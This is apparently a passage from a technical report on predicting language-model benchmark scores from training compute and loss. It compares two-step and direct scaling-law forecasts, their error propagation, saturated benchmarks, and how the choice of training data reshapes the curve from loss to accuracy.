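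score − R0 ≈ (A − R0) × (C/C_mid)^B

A later midpoint can offset a higher ceiling. With B = 1.23, doubling A − R0 and multiplying C_mid by 1.76 leaves this early part of the curve unchanged. On AIME 2024, a model that will level off at 36% would then look the same as one that will level off at 58%. Near the midpoint, the curve is close to a straight line in ln C with slope B(A − R0)/4, so a smaller B can also offset a higher ceiling.

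Cheng and colleagues also fitted a log-linear law, in which multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, with no ceiling. On AIME 2024 the two laws fitted almost equally well, with an R² of 0.981 for the sigmoid and 0.982 for the log-linear law. Their predictions differ by no more than about 0.3 points at 270, 810 and 2,430 GPU-hours. At 7,290 GPU-hours the sigmoid gives 34.7% and the log-linear law 37.5%, and at 21,870 they give 35.7% and 43.8%. That last tripling of compute therefore adds 1 point under the sigmoid and about 6 under the log-linear law.

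To see whether the straight line or the sigmoid was right, they continued training from 200 steps to 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, which had also trained on coding problems, levelled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. Some of the fitted ceilings were plainly not measurements, because they were at 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. The first model had this ceiling on MATH500, another mathematics test, where the second model's was 90.4%. It also had a 100% ceiling on the coding test LiveCodeBench, with a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours.

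A longer run can give a more precise estimate of the ceiling. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours and measured how often it solved 1,000 held-out mathematics problems. A sigmoid fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. Three repeated runs of the same recipe suggested an error margin of about 2 percentage points.

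A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100%. When they left out the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave 74%, while the sigmoid stayed at 64.5%. The two formulas become identical at high compute, and the power law recovered the right ceiling when they fitted only late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. When the fit included earlier data, the estimated ceiling depended largely on the formula. They had restricted the sigmoid's ceiling to between 45% and 80%, but 64.5% is well inside that range, so the restriction did not produce the result.

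The ceiling also depends on the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues used higher numerical precision in the model's final layer, one recipe's fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. A rival with the better recipe could overtake a developer who had ten times the reinforcement-learning compute but was already close to the lower ceiling.

### Saturated tests and wrong answer keys

By mid-2024 the leading models had reached the flat top of ARC Challenge. Meta's comparison of finished models includes these scores:

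| Model | ARC Challenge | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 53.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 405B | 96.9% | 51.1% |

The four models lie within half a point of each other on ARC Challenge and 18 points apart on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On ARC Challenge alone, they might seem equally capable. Half a point is also within the noise, since on a test of 1,000 questions the difference between two scores near 97% has a standard error of about 0.8 points if the models' errors are independent.

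Converting scores to logits undoes the compression near the top only if the ceiling is known, and mislabelled questions lower the ceiling. If the ceiling of ARC Challenge is 100%, the half-point lead of Llama 3 405B over GPT-4 is 0.16 logits. If 3% of the questions had wrong answer keys and the ceiling were 97%, the same two scores would be 1.8 logits apart, which is a large lead.

Wrong answer keys matter much less in the middle of the curve. An accuracy ceiling of 97% would reduce the 18.4-point gap in the illustrative table only to 17.6 points.

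## Ai2's small-model forecasts: how errors in the two steps combine

Meta forecast a single benchmark and did not publish the size of its error. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, by Bhagia and colleagues at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), forecast eight benchmarks and reported the error in each step.

Ai2 forecast the scores of two of its OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens (1.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion (3.9 × 10^23 FLOP). It based the forecasts on a "ladder" of 16 small models: four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with separate runs at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, just under 1% of the two targets' combined compute. Its largest run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the targets used about 80 and 200 times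 as much compute as any model in the ladder.

For the loss step, the team measured each model's loss on the text of the correct answers, in bits per byte, and fitted the Chinchilla formula with separate constants for each task. For the accuracy step, it fitted a sigmoid to about 1,400 checkpoints (copies of the small models saved during and after training). It added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy to stop noisy data from producing a meaningless curve. The models did not see the answer options, and the team counted the one with the lowest loss per byte as the model's answer.

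### Errors by step and by task

The percentages in this table are errors relative to the actual value for the 7B model. The last two columns give the final forecast errors in percentage points.

| Task | Loss | Accuracy, given the true loss | Accuracy, both steps | 7B, points | 13B, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
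| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7B model and 4.2 for the 13B. On MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of everyday reasoning (PIQA and Social IQa), the forecasts came within about 2 points. They failed on three science tests: ARC Challenge, ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The largest errors were on ARC Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. Meta's model was on the flat top of the curve, whereas the 7B OLMo model scored about 62%, on a steeper part of the curve where an error in loss has a much larger effect.

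The three failures are related to noise, which Bhagia and colleagues measured as the variation in the largest ladder model's results over its last ten checkpoints. Tasks with a noisier loss tended to have larger errors in the accuracy step, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tasks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.95 points on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, compared with 0.1 points on MMLU, which has 14,042.

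Shrinking the ladder of small runs to 0.1% of the 7B model's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Using larger ladder models improved the predictions more than training them longer. The full ladder still predicted HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa to within 3 points for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, although errors were larger overall.

### How an error in loss becomes an error in accuracy

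Let f be the true curve from loss to accuracy. Suppose the predicted loss is wrong by e, and the fitted curve is wrong by c at that point. If e is small enough for the curve to be nearly straight over that distance, the forecast is

f(L) + slope × e + c

The error is therefore slope × e + c. If the errors in the two steps are independent, their variances add:

Var(accuracy) ≈ slope² × Var(loss) + Var(curve)

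If the two errors are correlated, the total includes a third term, 2 × slope × Cov(loss error, curve error), which can make the total larger or smaller.

Ai2's published constants imply that its 7B model lost about 1.1 points of accuracy on ARC Challenge for each 0.01 bits per byte of extra loss. The loss forecast was about 0.05 bits per byte too high, which lowered predicted accuracy by 5.8 points. The sigmoid was also too low by 4.7 points, or 7.6% of the actual score. The two errors add up to 10.5 points, close to the 10.4 points by which the forecast missed.

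On Social IQa the two errors partly cancelled. The loss forecast was again too high, which lowered predicted accuracy by about 4 points, but the sigmoid overestimated accuracy by 2.8 points, so the final forecast missed by only 1.2 points. On CommonsenseQA the curve relating loss to accuracy is unusually shallow, so an error of almost 12% in the loss caused an error of only about 4% in accuracy.

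The team also tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, since a model's answer depends on them too. This cut the average relative error of the accuracy step from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the new loss varied within a very narrow range, so small errors in predicting it led to larger errors in accuracy. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 nats corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. An error of 0.6% in the 13B model's loss on that task became an error of 2.9% in accuracy. Averaged over the eight tasks, the final errors rose to 5.1 points for the 7B model and 5.3 for the 13B.

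### From a score to a gap

For a comparison between developers, the relevant error is the one in the difference between two forecasts. If both models are on a stretch of the curve with roughly the same slope, then

Var(accuracy gap) ≈ slope² × Var(loss gap) + Var(difference between the curve errors)

If each loss forecast has variance v and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the loss gap is 2v(1 − ρ). The gap is therefore less certain than either loss if the errors are independent, but its variance falls to a fifth of v if their correlation is 0.9.

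An error that shifts both loss forecasts in the same direction mostly cancels in the gap between them, as with the two Chinchilla fits. On a sigmoid where 0.01 nats corresponds to 3.6 points, the disagreement between those fits at 10^25 FLOP changes a single model's predicted score by 27 points, but changes the predicted gap from a tenfold lead by only 5. A shared error still has some effect because it moves both models to a part of the curve where the slope may differ.

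An error in the compute exponent does not cancel, because the exponent determines the ratio between the two reducible losses. If the rival's reducible loss is known, an error in γ changes the loss gap by about

leader's reducible loss × ln(r) × error in γ

For a tenfold lead at 10^25 FLOP and an error of 0.01, this is 0.095 × 2.30 × 0.01, or 0.002 nats, which is about 0.8 points on the same sigmoid. The effect grows with the compute ratio.

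Ai2's two target models, whose compute differs by a factor of 2.4, show how forecast errors can mostly cancel when the models are compared. On ARC Challenge, the forecasts were too low by 10.4 and 11.1 points, so the predicted gap between the models was off by only 0.7 points. On ARC Easy, the predicted gap was off by 2 points. The actual gaps, calculated from the reported percentage errors, were only about 2 points on ARC Challenge and 3 on ARC Easy, so the ARC Easy forecast missed most of the difference between the models even though most of the error had cancelled.

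Curve errors cancel only if both models follow the same curve. When Bhagia and colleagues used the more common test format, which lists the options in the prompt and asks for a letter, the 7B and 13B models followed different curves despite having the same training data. The small models scored close to chance in this format, so the team had to fit each target's curve to the target's own checkpoints, taken up to halfway through training for the 7B model and up to a quarter of the way for the 13B. This reduced the errors on MMLU to 0.3 and 0.4 points, but such a forecast can be made only once the expensive training run is well under way.

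### A tenfold advantage from end to end

Under the two Chinchilla fits, a tenfold compute lead at 10^25 FLOP produces a loss gap of roughly 0.05 to 0.07 nats. This example assumes a four-option test on which accuracy follows a sigmoid in loss, with a ceiling of 97% and an illustrative steepness of 15 to 25 per nat. Multiplying the loss gap by the steepness puts the leader 0.75 to 1.75 logits ahead. The table shows the resulting accuracy gap for a rival scoring 52%, half a logit below the sigmoid's midpoint, and for one scoring 94%, three logits above it.

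| Loss gap (nats) | Steepness (per nat) | Lead in logits | Gap if rival scores 52% | Gap if rival scores 94% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 0.75 | 13.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.07 | 15 | 1.05 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 1.20 | 20.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1.25 | 21.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.07 | 25 | 1.75 | 28.8 | 2.8 |

A tenfold advantage therefore adds about 13 to 29 points in the middle of the curve and 2 to 3 near the ceiling. A threefold advantage, with a loss gap of 0.02 to 0.03 nats, adds 5 to 13 points in the middle and 1 or 2 near the ceiling.

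The benchmark gap depends most on the rival's position on the curve. Starting from the middle row, moving the rival from 52% to 94% shrinks the gap by 18.5 points. Raising the steepness from 15 to 25 widens it by 9.5 points, and raising the loss gap from 0.05 to 0.07 widens it by 6.4. If the rival's current score is public, its position is known, and steepness is the largest remaining source of uncertainty. If half of each range is one standard deviation, steepness accounts for about 70% of the variance in the lead measured in logits.

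A finite test adds sampling noise. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points for a score of 52% and 2.0 points for a score of 73%. The difference between the scores has a standard error of 3.0 points if the models' mistakes are independent, and usually less if both models tend to miss the same questions. Combined with the uncertainty about steepness and loss, this gives the 21-point gap a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Near the ceiling, a true gap of 2.4 points has a standard error of 1.4, so the better model has about a one in twenty chance of scoring lower. In the middle of the curve, 500 questions would often be too few to establish a 5-point gap from a threefold lead.

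With Ai2's constants, the same calculation can use measured curves instead of an assumed steepness. The leader here is the 13B model. Its hypothetical rival has a tenth of the compute and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so it has 4.2 billion parameters and is trained on 1.6 trillion tokens. The results are approximate because the paper rounds its exponents to two decimal places.

| Task | Gap in task loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy gap (points) | Forecast error for the 13B model (points) |
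|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.083 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.140 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.038 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.039 | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| PIQA | 0.045 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 0.027 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.035 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 0.030 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

On these curves, a tenfold compute lead raises scores by 2 to 7 points. On three of the eight tasks, the error in forecasting a single model's score is larger than that.

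These gaps are much smaller than 13 to 29 points because the curves are shallower. Unlike the 94% example, none of the tasks is near its ceiling. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, the same tenfold lead would lower the loss on general text by about 0.096 nats. It moves the leader only 0.13 to 0.48 logits ahead on these tasks, so their steepness is about 1.3 to 5 per nat of general loss, far below the illustrative 15 to 25. With a steepness of 5, a loss gap of 0.05 to 0.07 nats would produce a gap of 4 to 6 points in the middle of the curve. Larger values may suit a test on which models are improving rapidly, as both OLMo models did for a while when the prompt included the answer options. An outsider who knows the exact loss gap still cannot tell whether the benchmark gap is 5 points or 25 without a curve fitted to that benchmark.

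### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

If the loss step adds error, a forecaster could leave it out. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this at Apple with 130 training runs of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. Their law is

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0, and A and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. Two developers on the same curve are then related by

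leader's Q = (rival's Q)^(r^(−α))

so the compute ratio r and the rival's score are enough to predict the leader's score, once α is known. With an invented α of 0.2, a rival at 50% would be 15 points behind a leader with ten times the compute, and a rival at 95% would be 2 points behind.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted this law to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter with between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP, leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance. They tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute than the cut-off. They also tested a more flexible direct law, in which one power law gives way smoothly to another, and two versions of the two-step method. These averages cover several benchmarks:

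| Method | Error beyond the cut-off (points) | Relative error beyond the cut-off | Fitting error below the cut-off (points) | R² below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 1.5 | 2.0% | 1.1 | 0.986 |
| Direct, broken power law | 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.7 | 0.993 |
| Two-step, straight line | 4.4 | 6.7% | 2.3 | 0.943 |
| Two-step, sigmoid | 4.7 | 6.4% | 1.7 | 0.974 |

The direct methods had less than half the error of the two-step ones. The paper attributes this to errors compounding across the two steps, as the propagation rule would suggest. It also reports that the two-step methods often fitted the runs used for fitting better. On ARC Challenge, for example, the two-step sigmoid fitted more closely than the broken power law but extrapolated worse. In the table, however, the two-step methods had worse fits as well as worse forecasts on average. Even so, a good fit is a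 poor guide to forecast accuracy, since the broken power law fitted the small runs more closely than the simple power law but predicted the large runs less accurately.

The simple power law has only two constants to estimate, which explains part of the result but not all of it, since the broken power law has six and still beat both two-step methods. In a separate comparison across all twelve benchmarks, the simple law's error averaged 2.0 points and reached 5.6 on the word-problem test GSM8K.

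### What defenders of the two-step method can reply

The Apple forecasts reached at most 6.7 times beyond the data, compared with 80 and 200 times for Ai2's. A method that is better over the shorter range may not be better over the longer one.

Ai2 also tried predicting accuracy in a single step, from model size and training tokens, and the average error exceeded 30 points for both targets. The single-step formula fit worse than the two-step method on four of the eight tasks, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula gave model size no effect. This is weaker evidence against direct prediction than it seems, because the formula had seven constants and the team had only 16 finished models to fit it to, whereas the two-step method could also use the intermediate checkpoints.

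Direct prediction has more trouble with tests that small models cannot do. If every small model scores zero, the scores show no trend to extrapolate, even though loss on the correct answers may already be improving. Krajewski and colleagues found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by task. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Marin's Delphi models. A direct law fitted to models with up to 10^20 FLOP missed the 10^23 FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9% by 13 points. Including models with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

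Keeping the steps separate also helps a forecaster see what to fix. On ARC Challenge, Ai2's loss forecast and sigmoid were both wrong, so the team could try a different loss. Replacing task-specific loss with loss on general web text reduced the error from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the 7B model and from 11.1 to 2.5 for the 13B. Across all eight tasks, the average errors fell to 2.0 and 3.5 points, although web-text loss did worse on five of them. The team still recommends task-specific loss, because web text may have little in common with a new task.

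The loss step is most worth keeping when comparing companies with different recipes. If both companies' losses on the same text are available, a forecaster can predict accuracy from those losses without extrapolating from compute.

### Giving the forecast more information

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* shows that benchmark forecasts have a sizeable error even when the loss is known perfectly. The paper compares the usual sigmoid with NeuNeu, a small neural network that predicts the rest of a training run from the first 20%. NeuNeu's inputs are the model's earlier benchmark scores and the probabilities the model gave to 256,000 individual tokens, rather than the average of those probabilities. Its training data came from 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

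Across 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points and the sigmoid's was 3.56, even though the researchers gave the sigmoid the true future loss. The 3.56 points are thus an estimate of the curve error alone. If two developers' models had independent curve errors of that size, the standard deviation of the 21-point gap in the earlier example would rise from 6.5 to at least 8 points. The sigmoid also picked the better of two differently trained models 63.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for NeuNeu.

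About 90% of the improvement came from replacing the sigmoid with a flexible model that used past scores. Individual token probabilities provided the remaining 10%, and average loss didn't improve predictions beyond what past scores gave. The result supports tracking a benchmark directly more than it supports measuring loss in finer detail. It also helps explain why a fixed formula has trouble, since some tasks level off or get worse as models grow, leaving no single trend to fit.

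*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* instead measures how well a model predicts worked solutions written by an expert or a stronger model. The researchers compute statistics such as how often the next token is among the model's five most likely, and can give more weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. They then choose, from the 80 resulting measures, the one that extrapolates best on early checkpoints.

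They tested this on a single training run of OLMo-3-7B, predicting final accuracy on ten tasks from the first eighteenth of the run. Forecasts from the new measures had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from general loss and 5.5 for one from compute. But the new measures were the most accurate on only five tasks, including HellaSwag, where their error was 0.3 points against 9.4 for loss. On ARC Easy, the loss forecast was off by 0.1 points and the new measures by 4.9.

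The same statistics may be more useful for comparing developers. Among 18 reasoning models from six families, loss on web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with scores on hard benchmarks. A combination of the 80 measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks held out from the fitting, compared with 0.54 for the best single measure. No single measure worked in every case, so a forecaster needs some benchmark results to fit the combination.

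van Adrichem and colleagues deal with scores near zero by making the test easier. They show a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of tokens, and vary the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with help even in models that fail without it. The researchers fit one sigmoid to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to forecast the ordinary score. With a stronger model providing the help, they used Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP to predict the GSM8K score at 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points. With partial solutions, across several model families and hard benchmarks, the approach reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

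This is still direct prediction, without loss as an intermediate step, and it works over a thousandfold range of compute. But it requires a family of smaller models built with the same recipe, which a developer has for its own models but often lacks for a rival's.

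## The 46-task reanalysis: how often loss predicts task scores

The two-step method needs benchmarks whose scores follow loss along a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) counted how often this happens across 46 tasks, using models that Gadre and colleagues had trained to study overtraining. On 18 of the tasks (39%), scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

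Their test of predictability builds on a law that Gadre and colleagues had proposed for the average error rate over many tasks:

error rate = ε − h × e^(−gL)

Here L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a model with very high loss, and h and g are fitted constants. Plotting the error rate against e^(−gL) instead of L turns the curve into a straight line. (The lower part of a sigmoid has almost the same shape, so the two formulas differ mainly for strong models.) Lourie and colleagues called a task predictable if its results fell close to a line after such a transformation. They sorted the tasks by the shape of the plots and gave no numerical cut-off, so another reader might sort a few differently.

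The remaining 28 tasks fell into five classes. On inverse tasks, scores get worse as loss improves, which can happen when a better predictor of human text is more likely to repeat a popular wrong answer. On nonmonotonic tasks, such as CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores change direction as loss falls. Scores on noisy tasks improve overall but with too much scatter for a useful forecast, and scores on trendless tasks show no relation to loss. On breakthrough tasks, scores barely move at first and then rise quickly along a sigmoid, much like the MMLU scores that Du and colleagues found stayed at chance until loss fell to 2.2 nats.

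The 39% figure probably understates how often the two-step method could work. Breakthrough tasks fail the straight-line test, but the sigmoid that Meta and Ai2 used fits them once some models are past the bend in the curve. Also, 95 of the 104 models that Gadre and colleagues trained had 411 million parameters or fewer, and models that small do little better than guess on hard tasks. For their main results, Gadre and colleagues kept only the 17 of 46 tasks on which at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points. Small models don't explain every failure, though, because CommonsenseQA passed that filter and was still nonmonotonic.

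### The text used to measure loss

Lourie and colleagues also showed that the choice of text for measuring loss can change which training data looks better. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of English web pages with very little code, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mix that includes code. They measured every model's loss on both C4 and a collection covering 100 programming languages.

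HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short passage. On this task, the two groups of models lay on the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but the models trained on C4 appeared far better when loss was measured on code.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a C4 model and a RedPajama model both score 60% on HellaSwag and have the same loss on web text. The RedPajama model was trained on plenty of code and has a loss of 1.2 nats on it, while the C4 model has a loss of 1.8. A RedPajama model with a code loss of 1.8 would be much weaker, scoring perhaps 45%. At equal code loss, the C4 model is therefore 15 points ahead, so C4 looks like the better training data for HellaSwag even though the two original models score the same. A curve relating code loss to score, fitted to the RedPajama models, would underpredict the C4 model's score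 by 15 points.

The order reversed on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation. RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models at a given loss on web text but lower at a given loss on code.

### The same task in two laboratories

Lourie and colleagues also compared these results with a second set of models, which Magnusson and colleagues at Ai2 had trained on several of the same collections of text. To give both sets the same horizontal axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on C4 of 200 checkpoints from the second set. The checkpoints came from models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters.

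Ten tasks appeared in both studies, and the paper highlights three on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of noise. BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal the one seen in the first.

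The studies also used different prompts, different numbers of worked examples, and sometimes a different question format. The first study's software offered fewer answer choices on CommonsenseQA, which raises the score from guessing. It also had wrong answer labels for Social IQa, so Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis. A curve fitted in one laboratory may therefore be wrong for another's scores on a test of the same name.

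### Training data sets the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, looked for what determines the relation between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. They changed one part of the training recipe at a time and compared more than 6,000 checkpoints. The relation generally followed

task loss = K × (general loss − E1)^κ + E2

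where K and κ are fitted constants, and E1 and E2 are the floors on the two kinds of text for a given set of training data. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture moved it only a little, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost no effect.

Their results for three models with 421 million parameters show how much the choice of training data matters. All three use Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformer that most language models use, and each was trained on about 8 billion tokens, which took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. FineWeb-Edu is a set of web pages selected for educational value, and the Pile is a mixed collection that includes papers and code. The last column gives the average score on five tasks.

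| Training data | Loss on C4 | Loss on the Pile | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag answers | MMLU answers | Average task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.66 | 4.02 | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | 3.70 | 2.75 | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| C4 | 3.17 | 4.13 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

Each model has the lowest loss on the kind of text it was trained on. The models trained on the Pile and on C4 have nearly the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but the C4 model's loss is 0.29 nats lower on HellaSwag answers and 0.53 nats higher on MMLU answers. Average loss across five text collections doesn't match the task results either. The Pile model has the lowest average of the three (3.41 nats) and the FineWeb-Edu model the highest (3.63), but the FineWeb-Edu model does best on the tasks by a wide margin.

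When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a Llama model of about the same size on each dataset, the average task loss differed from Mamba's by only 0.02 to 0.16 nats. These were small models, and a lower loss on the correct answer does not guarantee a higher score. Still, the results suggest that two developers need separate curves if their data differ, but can share one if only their architectures differ.

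A developer can also choose data to suit a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark training questions and keeps the top tenth. Models with 7 billion parameters, each trained on 140 billion tokens, gave these scores:

| Benchmark used to select data | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
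| HellaSwag | 61.5% | 28.7% |
| MMLU | 50.8% | 53.0% |

Both models used the same compute, but the first scores 11 points higher on one test and 24 points lower on the other, where it barely beats the 25% expected from guessing.

Training on data selected for ten standard benchmarks together matched the average score of strong existing filters with 1.8 to 2.8 times less compute, and that of unfiltered data with 4.7 times less. The reduction relative to unfiltered data ranged from 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, to 10.4-fold on ARC Easy. In a longer run, the targeted model scored 1.7 points higher on those ten benchmarks than a model trained with a standard filter, but 2.1 points lower on 39 others. Scores on the usual benchmarks can therefore favour a developer who selected training data with them in mind.

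### Some tokens matter more than others

Average loss weights every token equally, although some tokens are much more informative about a particular ability. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a small scoring model to weight the tokens in 550 sample texts so that the weighted loss would predict benchmark scores. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, for example, the weights for a reasoning benchmark were higher on tokens that a model can predict only by tracking the swaps.

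They fitted the weights on smaller open models from several developers and tested them on larger ones. The typical error on MMLU was about 4 points with weighted loss, 15 with ordinary loss and 18 with loss on the correct answers, the measure Meta had used for Llama 3. (These are square roots of the paper's mean squared errors.) On GSM8K the errors were about 8, 27 and 31 points. Ordinary loss did slightly better than weighted loss on HellaSwag, with an error of 5.6 points against 6.7.

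The comparison puts ordinary loss at a disadvantage because many of the models were chat versions, and fine-tuning for chat changes how well a model predicts ordinary text. Fitting the weights also requires benchmark scores from many models. But the results are consistent with the previous table, where models with equal loss on one text had learned to predict different things.

### Probability on the wrong answers

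Scores can be irregular even when one developer trains every model on the same data. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces part of this irregularity to how multiple-choice tests turn probabilities into scores.

Suppose a model gives the correct option on a four-option question a probability of 0.4, which is a loss of 0.92 nats. The model answers correctly if it gives each wrong option 0.2, but wrongly if it gives one of them 0.6 and the others nothing. A forecaster who knows only the loss on the correct answer therefore cannot tell which option the model will choose.

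Schaeffer and colleagues followed individual questions through each step of the scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options summed to 1, the share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, a smoother measure, did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

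As models improve, they usually assign more probability to the wrong options as well as the correct one, but for a given probability on the correct answer, the probability on a wrong one can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these variations do not simply cancel out over a test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer, so gains on some questions need not offset losses on others. They suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but did not show that such forecasts would be accurate.

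### Averages do better

Much of the irregularity disappears when forecasters average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues fitted their law to six models, then used it to forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with about 20 times as much compute as the six combined. The table gives the error in each forecast as a percentage of the model's actual error rate.

| Training data | ARC Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
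|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 2.9% |

If a model gets 30% of questions wrong, an 80% relative error means the forecast missed by 24 percentage points. The forecasts of the average were much more accurate, and they remained good when Gadre and colleagues included all 46 tasks. The smallest errors were partly luck. Without the largest of the six models, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.6%.

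Those forecasts all concern models trained on the same data. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that loss also predicts scores across developers. It compared 31 public models from many organisations on 12 benchmarks, measuring loss in bits per character on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen. Average scores fell almost linearly as loss rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 points. Scores on most individual benchmarks also fell roughly linearly, with correlations of −0.95 on the trivia test TriviaQA and −0.89 on MMLU.

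Several choices helped Huang and colleagues find a strong relation between loss and benchmark scores. They measured loss on web pages to predict knowledge scores, on code to predict programming scores and on mathematics papers to predict mathematics scores. The relation became much weaker when they used web pages for mathematics or code for general knowledge, as the reversals on HellaSwag and CoQA would suggest. They also studied only well-trained base models, and they left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these had probably trained on some of the test questions. DeepSeek's coding models consistently scored above the fitted line, perhaps because of task-specific training data.

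In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) added newer coding models to the same kind of comparison and found no clear linear relation. They then briefly trained every model on answer formats and tested it on several programming languages and kinds of task. With these changes, the logarithm of the average score was close to linear in loss, with a correlation of −0.956. On this curve, a given loss gap multiplies the score by a constant factor, so it adds more points for models that already score well. Such a curve looks straight over a narrow range, which may be why Huang and colleagues saw a line. Fits to single kinds of task were again clearly worse than the fit to the average.

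### Two developers with different data

Let f_A and f_B be the curves that turn loss into a benchmark score for developers A and B, and let L_A and L_B be their losses on the same text. The gap in their scores is

f_A(L_A) − f_B(L_B) = [f_A(L_A) − f_A(L_B)] + [f_A(L_B) − f_B(L_B)]

The first bracket is A's gain from its lower loss, and the second is the difference between the two curves at equal loss. If data determines the curves, more compute changes only the losses. The two-step method, as usually applied, assumes the second bracket is zero.

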